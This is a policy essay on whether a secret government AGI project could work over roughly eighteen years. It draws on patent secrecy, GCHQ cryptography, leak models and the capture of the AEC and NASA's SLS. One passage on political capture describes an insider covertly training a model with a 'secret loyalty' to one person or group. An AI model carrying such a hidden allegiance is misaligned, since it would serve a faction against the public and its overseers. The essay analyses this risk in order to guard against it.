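To measure commercial use, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups.

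Secrecy also achieved its purpose, as new technical words from the secret patents did not spread through other patents and books until 1945, when their use suddenly rose. Gross cannot be sure that companies invented less, because some may have kept their inventions to themselves instead of patenting them. He thinks a real fall in research is more likely, because large companies, which are best placed to rely on trade secrets, reacted least.

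The oldest secrecy orders that the Patent Office cancelled in November 1945 had lasted only a little over five years. Eighteen years of secrecy could prevent several generations of follow-on work instead of one. The result for contractors suggests that a project could limit this damage by sharing its findings widely among cleared companies, but each additional company would give spies another target.

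### Public-key cryptography

Two of the wartime patents, both on codes, stayed secret until 2000. By then outsiders had transformed cryptography. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. With public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps secret a second key that decodes it.

The best-known method uses prime numbers. With the primes 3 and 11, the public key could be their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the private exponent, 7, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 4. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily find the private exponent. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to recover them from their product on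 an ordinary computer.

Staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered all of this before the academics who became famous for it.

| Discovery | In secret at GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message can be secure without a shared secret key | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| A working method based on primes | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
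| A way for two strangers to agree on a key in public | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

GCHQ acknowledged its work on public-key cryptography only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Secrecy hid GCHQ's role for 27 years but kept the idea from the public for only six. GCHQ made little use of the idea during that time, partly because computers were too slow. The British inventors got no credit until late in life, and American academics and companies obtained the patents. Open publication let mathematicians around the world try to break the new codes, which gave users a reason to trust the ones that survived.

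US officials tried to slow the outside work but could not make its central ideas secret again. In July 1977 a National Security Agency employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing papers on codes might break arms export rules. On a lawyer's advice, Hellman presented his students' work at a conference that autumn to spare them the legal risk. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on a code device by a Wisconsin professor, George Davida, and on a voice scrambler by inventors in Seattle. It withdrew both within months after public protests. The agency then arranged for researchers to submit papers voluntarily before publication, and export controls on strong encryption lasted into the late 1990s.

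The longer a secret has to last, the more likely outsiders are to discover it independently. If they have a 15 per cent chance of finding an idea in any year, they have a 39 per cent chance within three years and a 95 per cent chance within eighteen. AI researchers seem to rediscover things at least that quickly. Harris and Harris report that the Chinese lab DeepSeek published three simple techniques that together made training more than ten times as efficient, and say that American labs develop this kind of advantage in private. It may therefore be worth keeping a method secret for a year or two, but few methods that a project classifies in 2027 are likely to give it an advantage in 2045.

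### Whether a secret can last eighteen years

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how long a group can hide something. He wanted to test conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. If *N* people know the secret and each has a yearly chance *p* of giving it away, the yearly rate of exposure is

φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

and the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is

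*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ)

Grimes based his estimate of *p* on three scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, he used figures of 30,000 staff and six years, which give a *p* of 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gives 4.20 in a million. A scandal over faulty forensic evidence at the FBI gives 245 in a million. All three values follow from his inputs. The table applies the lowest and highest values to an AGI project.

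| People who know | 3 years, low leak rate | 18 years, low leak rate | 18 years, high leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 31% | Over 99.9% |
| 130,000 | 71% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last row is roughly the size of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. The first is closer to the few dozen people who Aschenbrenner thinks need to know the details of a breakthrough.

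Grimes's original formula gave wrong results when the number of people who knew a secret changed. It multiplied the latest yearly risk by the whole time elapsed, so the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could fall as those people died. Five weeks later, Grimes (2016) replaced it in *Correction* with a formula that adds up the risk over time. The error does not affect the table, which assumes a constant number of people. A real project would have turnover, though, and former staff would still know the secret. If 500 of 5,000 staff leave each year and the project replaces them, 14,000 people know the secret after eighteen years. At the low leak rate, the corrected formula then gives about a 50 per cent chance of exposure, compared with 63 per cent under the original.

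The inputs are a bigger problem than the formula. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. Grimes also counted whole agencies, although far fewer people knew about each scandal, and this makes secrets look easier to keep. If only 1,000 people knew about PRISM, *p* rises to about 123 in a million, and a staff of 5,000 would almost certainly leak within eighteen years. Hagen also rejects the assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Several insiders had described the NSA's mass surveillance before Edward Snowden did, but he had documents to prove it.

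Even with perfect inputs, the model would be a weak guide to theft by another state. It treats leaks as rare and independent accidents or acts of conscience, and leaves out outsiders' efforts to uncover the secret. A foreign intelligence service looks for the people with the most valuable knowledge and the strongest reasons to cooperate, and it keeps what it learns secret. If it approaches ten people a year and each has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, it has a 26 per cent chance of recruiting someone within three years and an 84 per cent chance within eighteen, however many staff the project employs.

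The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from most Americans, and even from most of its own workers, but Soviet intelligence still learned about the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy on 29 August 1949. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme only a year or two, because it still had to find uranium, build reactors and solve many problems itself. At least three other people at Los Alamos were passing on secrets, and historians publicly identified one of them, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

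Someone who stole an AGI model would need many chips to run it, but could skip most of the work that the Soviet engineers had to repeat. Strong protection for the weights therefore makes sense even if methods leak. It matters most at the end of a long project, because weights from 2027 would be of little use to a rival in 2045.

### Safety research behind closed doors

Secrecy limits who can check whether a powerful system is safe. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo expects that only a small group inside the leading project would know what its best systems could do, and that even fewer people would work on keeping them under control. Those people would be in a hurry, and their employer would have chosen them. Outside experts who might notice a fatal mistake would be studying older models. The public would have no chance to object to a decision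 that could put enormous power in a few hands.

He used to worry that openness would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will find out what is happening even if Americans do not. He cites the Manhattan Project, which the US government kept secret from its own citizens but not from its main rival.

A small group of reviewers can miss flaws that a larger group would probably find. If each reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of spotting a particular flaw in a system, ten have a 40 per cent chance of finding it between them, and a hundred have a 99 per cent chance, assuming they think independently. But reviewers with the same training and employer tend to overlook the same things, so adding ninety people from inside the project would help less than adding ninety outsiders.

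Security also slows researchers inside the project. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security good enough to stop a state would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. Aschenbrenner's list includes a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. If approval adds a week to a two-week experiment, a researcher who used to complete 26 a year completes 17. Harris and Harris want the government to help pay for software that makes secure work less cumbersome.

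Openness has safety risks too. A paper that explains how to get around a model's safeguards helps attackers as well as defenders, and a thief with the weights can remove the safeguards. Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead of a year or two would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of a month or two would not. His point is strongest in a short race, because a project that is still looking for a way to build AGI has years in which outsiders could study its safety methods without getting a system worth stealing.

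Some checking is possible inside a closed system. Since 1952 the United States has had two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, and their scientists review each other's work. An AGI project could likewise give a rival team security clearances and full access. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that staff report to the leadership at fixed intervals, whenever training reaches a set scale, and whenever they detect a worrying ability. The proposal also includes formal ways to dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

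Such channels work only if people are willing to use them. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos, advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. In 1954 the government took away his security clearance, partly because of that advice. A scientist who loses a clearance cannot continue the work or explain the disagreement in public. Over eighteen years, a whole staff could learn to keep quiet after seeing a few cases like that.

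### Opening up later

Because a government can publish secret research later but cannot take back what it has published, it has good reason to start with secrecy when the danger is unclear, provided that it actually opens up once the danger has passed.

The United States partly lifted the secrecy around nuclear energy in the 1950s. In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly on reactors, and the next year the Atomic Energy Commission began giving companies access to secret information for civilian use. At a conference in Geneva in August 1955, American, Soviet and British scientists described reactor work that had been secret for a decade. In 1958 the three countries also opened up their research on producing power by fusion, the joining of light atoms. Their scientists discovered that they had separately built similar machines and had run into the same problem of hot gas escaping.

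In 1968 Soviet physicists reported far better results from a fusion device called the tokamak, and many Western scientists did not believe them. A British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the results in 1969. After this outside check, American laboratories soon switched to the Soviet design. Fusion research resembles AGI research on the slow route, because the researchers had decades of work ahead and no proven method. If fusion research had stayed secret, the Americans might have spent many more years on weaker designs.

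The nuclear reforms are less encouraging in other ways. They came only after the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs, so secrecy had already lost much of its value. Congress also kept the rule, still in force, that weapons information is secret from its creation. Reformers could separate reactors from bombs fairly well because they are different machines. But an AI model that helps a chemist find a drug may also help design a weapon, which would leave no obvious civilian part to release.

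The wartime patents show a more effective way to end secrecy. In August 1945 officials agreed to cancel every secrecy order after 90 days unless an agency asked for an exception, so agencies had to justify keeping a secret. By the end of the year fewer than 800 of about 11,200 orders remained, and most of those concerned nuclear energy. But the end of the war had given officials an occasion to lift the orders. A project still waiting for AGI would have no such occasion, so Congress would have to write the expiry date into law at the start. Under the Moynihan Commission's ten-year rule, a document from 2027 would open in 2037 unless an agency renewed its case, early enough for outsiders to correct a mistake before 2045. Under the thirty-year limit, it could stay closed until 2057.

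If governments agree to hold AGI back, the case for keeping dangerous methods secret is stronger, because hidden programmes could use published methods for as long as the agreement lasted. But the governments would have to show each other their data centres and explain what they were training. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, and Congress did not restore close cooperation until 1958. A similar law for AI could make it a crime for American officials to give Chinese inspectors the information they need.

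## How the agency can be captured before the technology exists

An agency is captured when it serves the interests of those it funds or oversees, or of the political leaders it answers to, instead of its public purpose. This can happen long before an AGI agency has built anything, because until then nobody can judge the agency by its product. If the project works in secret for decades, few outsiders will be able to notice.

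| Who gains control | What they want | What it might look like in an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | More orders on easy terms | The agency keeps paying a lab whose models have stopped improving |
| Legislators with local interests | Jobs at home | Congress writes a particular data centre into the budget |
| The agency's own staff | Secure careers, and proof that they were right | Managers lower the goal instead of admitting that their method has failed |
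| A president or faction | A powerful tool that answers to them | The White House replaces independent scientists with loyalists |

### Theories of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seek out regulation and usually get the kind that suits them, such as rules that keep out competitors. A few companies with a lot to gain organize more easily than millions of people who each lose a little. If a project overpays its contractors by $1 billion a year, the overpayment costs each American about $3. Hardly anyone will write to Congress about $3, but the contractors can employ full-time lobbyists.

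The political scientist Marver Bernstein had earlier described capture as a kind of ageing, in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). A new commission starts with public support and energy. Then people forget the scandal that led to it, Congress loses interest, and only the regulated companies still pay attention. In old age the commission mostly protects existing arrangements. An AGI agency founded in 2027 would have nearly eighteen years to age this way before January 2045.

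The railway lawyer Richard Olney had noticed the same tendency in 1892, when he advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law regulating his business, because the older a commission gets, "the more inclined it will be found to take the business and railroad view". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that scholars have quoted this letter for decades as evidence of capture, although it contains only a prediction. They think people diagnose capture far too readily. Stigler inferred the purpose of a policy from who gained by it, but every policy benefits someone, so this method can make any policy look captured. An AGI project that buys chips will enrich chipmakers whether or not they influence it improperly.

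Carpenter and Moss therefore set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the change. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this "exceptionally demanding" and notes that perhaps no case passes without controversy. Carpenter and Moss think the closest case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares until Congress deregulated the airlines.

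The test would be even harder to apply to an AGI agency, because the public interest depends on which method will lead to AGI, and nobody can be sure of that until one works. An agency that renews the same lab's contract for the tenth time may be protecting a friend, or it may sincerely believe that the lab is on the right path, and proof either way would usually come only after the money had been spent.

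Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good an agency does, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish or replace the agency. They expect weak capture to be common, which is a reason to repair agencies more often than to close them.

### How one method becomes permanent

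Suppose the agency decides in 2027 to build AGI from large language models, the basis of today's leading systems. It signs long-term contracts with two labs and a chipmaker, and hires people who know that method. Within a few years, most of the experts who can advise it have worked for its suppliers or hope to. The suppliers employ people in dozens of congressional districts, whose representatives defend the contracts in every budget negotiation.

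In 2033 a small company proposes a different method, and the agency asks its own experts whether to fund it. They can honestly say no, because they know the current method's strengths in detail and it has six years of results, while the company has only a few small experiments. Saying yes would also put some of their colleagues out of work and force the agency's leaders to tell Congress that they had backed the wrong method.

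Suppose the new method is better, and the agency has a 20 per cent chance of switching to it in the first year. The result depends on whether that chance stays the same or shrinks as more people come to depend on the old method.

| Yearly chance of switching | Switched within 3 years | Switched within 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 49% | 98% |
| Starts at 20% and falls by a third each year | 37% | 47% |

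These numbers are invented, but they illustrate when a long wait helps. Eighteen years is ample time for an agency that stays open-minded to correct a mistake, but if the agency becomes less willing to revise its commitments, the last fifteen years add very little to the chance of correction.

This kind of capture does the most damage if AGI comes from methods unlike today's, and the need for new methods is also one of the likelier reasons AGI would take until the 2040s. In that case, an agency founded in 2027 would have chosen its staff, suppliers and buildings to suit a method that doesn't lead to AGI. The longer the agency existed, the more people would have a reason to deny that the method was inadequate.

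If governments are deliberately holding AGI back, the method for building it is already known, and committing to that method has fewer downsides. The agency would be an ordinary regulator, and Stigler's and Bernstein's theories of regulatory capture would apply to it directly. The labs it oversaw would profit from a higher limit on capability and would ask for one every year, while the public's fear of the technology faded.

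### The Atomic Energy Commission

The five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the closest American precedent. After Congress ended the AEC's monopoly on reactors in 1954, the agency had to build weapons, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from it at the same time. A single committee of senators and representatives, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, supervised the AEC and wrote most of the laws that governed it.

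The hurry to build reactors in the 1950s came mainly from rivalry with the Soviet Union. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000), officials worried less about an energy shortage than about losing a "nuclear power race." The Joint Committee's Democrats thought private industry was too slow, and in 1956 they tried to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself. Their bill narrowly failed, but it left the AEC eager to show that companies were making progress.

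A group of electricity companies had applied that January to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to say the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the permit, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The AEC refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. In August the AEC approved construction by three votes to one. One commissioner in the majority admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

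Under the permit, the companies had to settle the safety questions before they could run the reactor. Ten years later, in October 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

Safety research also suffered. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's reactor regulation staff grew by about half, while its caseload grew about sevenfold. Companies were ordering reactors several times the size of any they had run. Experts realized that in reactors this large, melting fuel might break through the containment building, so safety depended on the emergency cooling system. The AEC nevertheless moved money from emergency cooling research to developing breeder reactors.

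In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90 per cent of the water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. A real core is 144 inches long, so the test did not prove that full-sized systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even withheld information from the Joint Committee. It then issued temporary rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The public hearings that followed lasted 135 days.

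The AEC also had to judge a rival to its favourite design. From 1965 to 1969, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran an experimental reactor with its fuel dissolved in molten salt. The laboratory's director, Alvin Weinberg, wanted to develop the design into a breeder, but the AEC had already committed to breeders cooled by liquid sodium. In 1972 AEC staff reviewed the design and listed serious problems with its materials. The agency stopped the work early in 1973. Weinberg, who had also raised concerns about reactor safety, lost his job at about the same time. Herbert MacPherson, who had led much of the Oak Ridge work, later wrote that hardly anyone outside the laboratory understood the design, while the sodium breeder had contracts in many parts of the country. The materials problems were real, though, and engineers still argue about whether the AEC chose badly.

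### What ended it, and what remains in dispute

Several defeats weakened the AEC before Congress broke it up. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". A new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal, and that October he told the industry to stop expecting the agency to fight its battles. In 1972 the AEC abandoned its plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine after the state's geologist and other scientists questioned the site.

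The energy crisis of 1973 and 1974 led to the agency's break-up. President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, presumably to license them faster. A Senate committee said its bill was meant to bring scattered energy research together and to improve the regulation of nuclear power. The break-up was therefore only partly a victory for safety. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). One became the regulator, and the other took over research and later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

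Walker thinks the AEC's leaders considered safety as important as growth but less urgent, and that its staff often imposed requirements the industry disliked. Some critics also exaggerated the danger. Two scientists at an AEC laboratory claimed that if everyone in the country received the permitted level of radiation, it would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. Most specialists thought this far too high, and the whole population could not have received that much radiation. The AEC still proposed to cut permitted releases about a hundredfold. Walker was the official historian of the AEC's successor, which may have made him sympathetic to the AEC, and he calls his conclusions about events after 1971 tentative.

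The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) does not clearly meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture by industry. Utilities pressed for faster licences in the late 1960s, but in the 1950s most were reluctant to build reactors, and the AEC had to persuade them. The agency's own mission and its congressional supporters explain its early behaviour better than company pressure does. An AGI agency's mission and political supporters could distort its decisions in the same way, even if it kept contractors from influencing them.

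Splitting the agency also left most of its technical commitments in place. The national laboratories were central to the transition, according to the Department of Energy (2025), and they still lead much of the government's research. Congress had authorized a large sodium breeder demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, in 1970, and did not cancel it until 1983, after spending more than $1 billion.

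### The Space Launch System

In 2010 President Obama proposed to cancel a NASA moon programme that had fallen behind schedule. Congress responded with a law that ordered NASA to build a large new rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and to use existing contracts and Space Shuttle parts where feasible. Senators from Florida, Texas and Alabama, which all have major NASA centres, led the effort. The law set a target of the end of 2016, but the rocket first flew in November 2022.

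SLS has suppliers in more than 40 states, which has helped it keep support in Congress. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to retire the rocket after its third flight. Within months Congress provided another $4.1 billion for a fourth and a fifth.

Auditors have particularly criticized two contracts for an upgraded version. The Boeing figures below come from an audit by NASA's inspector general, as reported in The Journal of Space Commerce's *NASA OIG Critical of Boeing in New Report*. The figures for the engineering company Bechtel come from a later memo quoted in NASA Watch's *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes*.

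| Contract | Original value | Later value | Original delivery date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stage, Boeing | $962 million | Over $2 billion | February 2021 | Delivery slipped to April 2027 |
| Mobile launch tower, Bechtel | $383 million | Almost $1.6 billion | March 2023 | NASA stopped the work in February 2026 |

The inspector general blamed the contractors, but also cited changing requirements, competing priorities and orders from Congress to speed up. FLYING reports that the auditors expected the upper stage to eventually cost $2.8 billion and criticized NASA for declining to penalize Boeing financially. They also faulted Bechtel for its reluctance to use NASA's expertise and its failure to track risks, according to *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*. Bechtel's contract covered its costs and added a fee that depended partly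 on performance, so the government bore most of the risk of overruns.

NASA took a different approach with its lunar landers, paying SpaceX and Blue Origin for a landing service while each company owns the lander it designs. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA's Moon Lander Programs* reports that SpaceX's contract had grown by 6 per cent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 per cent. Both companies have had technical problems that could still raise costs, and auditors found gaps in NASA's oversight of crew safety. This approach also requires the buyer to describe the finished product, and NASA can specify a Moon landing much more exactly than an AGI agency could specify AGI.

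The clearest sign of lock-in is Boeing's reported opposition to refuelling spacecraft in orbit, which lets small rockets do some of the work of a large one. George Sowers, former chief scientist at the rocket company United Launch Alliance, said in 2019 that Boeing, a part-owner of the company, had been furious about his team's papers on refuelling and had tried to get him fired. This is only his account, but both of NASA's new landers now depend on refuelling in space.

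Congress also protected SLS from competition by requiring NASA to use it for Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons. Congress relaxed the requirement at the end of 2020, and NASA paid SpaceX about $178 million to launch the probe instead, a small fraction of the price of an SLS launch.

By 2026 the rocket's upgrades were no longer protected from cancellation. According to NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), NASA planned to cancel or repurpose four systems with contracts worth $5.9 billion. These included the upper stage and the launch tower, but not the basic rocket. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, has asked for a separate cost and schedule baseline for the rocket's later flights. It also reports that NASA has taken no steps to estimate the full cost of the Artemis III mission.

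Supporters can reasonably reply that an elected Congress chose SLS openly, that the country benefits from keeping rocket engineers employed, and that the rocket worked on its first flight. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the strength of this reply depends on what the public interest is. Supporters of an AGI agency could make the same argument, but they might not have a comparable technical success to cite.

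### Capture by a president or faction

Unlike contractors, who want a project to continue, a political faction may want it to succeed for the faction's own benefit. In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson argue that a merger would make this kind of capture easier. It would remove the rival labs that could expose misconduct. Someone inside a single project could more easily give a model a secret loyalty by covertly training it to serve one person or group. The project would also have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have to use weaker ones. A president, whose time is limited, could work far more closely with one project than with several.

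Hadshar and Davidson accept that rules could limit the danger. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and Congress could forbid the project to lobby or to invest in the media. But officials can repeal such rules, whereas competing labs have to sell their products to survive. They are unsure how much a merger would add to the danger, because power over AI might become concentrated anyway.

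They do not consider an eighteen-year wait. If each of the five presidential elections from 2028 to 2044 has a 3 per cent chance of producing a president willing to abuse the project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent. Most of these presidents would inherit little more than data centres and a payroll. An early one could still do lasting harm by choosing loyal managers and dismissing inspectors, because successors would inherit both changes.

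Each party has a reason to limit the project's powers, because the other may inherit them, but this reason weakens as AGI gets closer. If officials in the autumn of 2044 expected to build AGI within months, the party in power would have far more to lose from an election defeat than any government before it.

Congress used to protect some agencies by letting the president remove their leaders only for neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court allowed this for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), but overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on the president's behalf. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct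 history.

The ruling directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss the heads of dozens of agencies at will. The Court counts issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing private parties as executive power. An AGI agency that could forbid a company's training run would almost certainly be exercising executive power too. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Congress created many agencies assuming they would have some independence. Congress could not now assume that about a new agency. The Court left open how far the president can dismiss lower officials, and the Research Service thinks the Court's reasoning might eventually extend to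 the job protections of ordinary civil servants.

The ruling weakens the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed to control training runs. Suppose the board has five members, and one term ends each year. Under the old protection from dismissal, a new president might have to wait up to three years to appoint a different majority, but without it, he or she could dismiss all five members on the first day. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to prepare for an internal power grab, but the project's warnings would go to the board and to executive branch officials. Those warnings would do little good if the president was behind the power grab.

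Congress can still write rules about how a board decides. The Research Service mentions a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present, and a requirement for more than a simple majority, which could give members from the other party a veto. The effect of a quorum depends on whether training needs the board's approval. If it does, dismissing the members stops the project until the Senate confirms new ones. If training goes ahead unless the board objects, dismissing them leaves the board unable to stop it.

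### Whether time corrects an agency

A long wait also gives courts, auditors and voters more time to put an agency right, and they have sometimes done so.

| Problem | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The AEC withholds its advisers' safety report, 1956 | Congress requires the AEC to publish such reports, 1957 | 1 year |
| Boeing misses the first delivery date for the SLS upper stage, 2021 | NASA drops it from its moon plans, 2026 | 5 years |
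| Congress authorizes the Clinch River breeder, 1970 | Congress cancels it, 1983 | 13 years |
| The AEC has to promote and regulate nuclear power, 1954 | Congress divides the agency, 1974 | 20 years |

A three-year project would have ended before most of these corrections came, while an eighteen-year project would have lasted long enough for three of the four. So the risk of capture does not simply grow with time. Congress moved quickly on the safety report because the AEC had embarrassed the Joint Committee and publication put nobody out of a job. The slower corrections threatened careers, contracts or the agency itself. The table includes only cases that were eventually corrected, so it probably makes agencies look easier to correct than they are.

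Most of the corrections depended on people outside the agency learning what it was doing. Environmental groups could sue the AEC because it had published its rules, and NASA's auditors publish their findings. In a classified project, outsiders would be in the same position as the governor of Michigan in 1956. Cleared auditors could still report to Congress in private, but voters could not act on the auditors' findings.

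Private competitors may be the best safeguard against the agency committing to a failing method, provided the project has not driven them out of the field. If another lab built a plainly better system in 2036, the agency would find it hard to keep rejecting that lab's method. But even a successful competitor might not be enough. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, which can carry about two thirds as much into orbit as the basic SLS, first flew in February 2018, and Congress was still funding new SLS flights seven years later.

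The *Slaughter* ruling could help here by letting a president who took office in January 2037 dismiss a board that had protected one supplier for ten years, without waiting for its members' terms to end. But that president could also replace the members with friends of a different supplier.

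## Project designs meant to last for decades

If AGI does not arrive until the 2040s, a government has time to build expertise before the work becomes dangerous. An agency founded in 2027 would employ few people who had trained a frontier model, and nobody could reliably tell it whether a much stronger one was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to produce a "safety case" before each major step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to run in a particular setting. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete one for models far more advanced than today's. A three-year project would therefore have to halt or drop the requirement, but over eighteen years researchers might learn to meet it.

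A public laboratory can also develop unproven methods, or inspection tools that only a future treaty would use. Companies have little reason to pay for either, because investors heavily discount profits from the 2040s. Voters can also replace the politicians in charge of a public project, while only shareholders can replace a company's directors. That advantage shrinks as the project classifies more of its work.

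Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a more radical reason for a government to lead. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project might gain so much power that its internal rules would become a constitution for the world. Nobody designed company law to govern that much power, and a company's AGI would probably answer to its chief executive or largest shareholders. The paper also predicts that a government would take over any private project that reached this point, so planning a public project early would avoid having to set one up in haste. It argues for a coalition of democracies under an explicitly interim agreement, because people could design better permanent arrangements later, with AGI's help.

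Forethought holds these views weakly and gives no overall verdict. By its own reasoning, a company is the builder least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government can watch it and step in, whereas only other countries could restrain a government. Public leadership might therefore make world rule by the builder more legitimate but also more likely. The argument for public leadership also depends on a sudden jump in capability, which Forethought, in its note on timelines, considers less likely if AGI comes late. The argument supports a project run by several governments much better than a purely American one.

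### Five designs

| Design | Who pays | Who decides | What is secret | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash project begun now | Congress, at $122 billion a year or more | A director who answers to the president | Nearly everything | Success, or a Congress that stops paying |
| Small standing programme | Congress, at about $2 billion a year until it expands | A director, with an outside panel to judge the technical signs | Dangerous results only | A failed review, or expansion into a full project |
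| Rival public laboratories | Congress, through separate budgets | Each laboratory's director, under one parent agency | Model weights and current designs, with access for the rival's reviewers | Closure of the weaker laboratory |
| Private labs under a statute | Investors and customers, with fees to fund the regulator | The companies, within legal limits | Weights and trade secrets, with inspectors inside | Business failure. Emergency control ends on a date set by law |
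| Jointly owned venture | Member states or shareholders | Weighted votes, with most power for the host country | Weights and methods, shared among members | Renegotiation, withdrawal or sale |

### A crash project begun now

In June 1980, after a second oil crisis, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make oil and gas from coal and shale. Its targets were 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and two million by 1992, and it had about $20 billion to start. President Reagan, who took office seven months later, had little enthusiasm for the idea, and oil prices soon began to fall. The corporation backed only a few projects and fell far short of its targets before Congress abolished it in 1986.

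An AGI project that won its funding by predicting success in 2030 could lose support as quickly as the U.S. Synthetic Fuels Corporation did. But closing the corporation was probably right, because cheap oil had removed most of the need for it.

### A small programme that waits for technical signs

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to spend $3 billion over fifteen years. Its scientists first mapped the genome and improved their methods. In 1996 the US National Institutes of Health paid six centres to test whether large-scale sequencing was practical, and full-scale work started only in 1999. The project finished in April 2003, two years early and slightly under budget.

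The public genome project expanded because of competition as well as technical progress. In May 1998 the scientists behind a new company, Celera, announced that they would sequence the genome within three years, and the public project brought its own deadline forward. An AGI programme might also expand in response to a competitor, whether or not the signs of a runway had appeared.

The programme's managers should not judge those signs themselves, since a finding that the time had come could multiply their budget. An outside panel could write the tests in advance and publish the results. Its members should not work for the programme or its suppliers, though such people would be hard to find if the field is small.

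### Rival public laboratories

The Atomic Energy Commission opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence had pressed for it, partly because Teller thought Los Alamos was too slow with the hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device two months after Livermore opened. Livermore's first two tests, in spring 1953, failed, and a third in 1954 fell far short of its expected power. But by 1960, Livermore's designers had produced a warhead small enough for the Polaris submarine missile.

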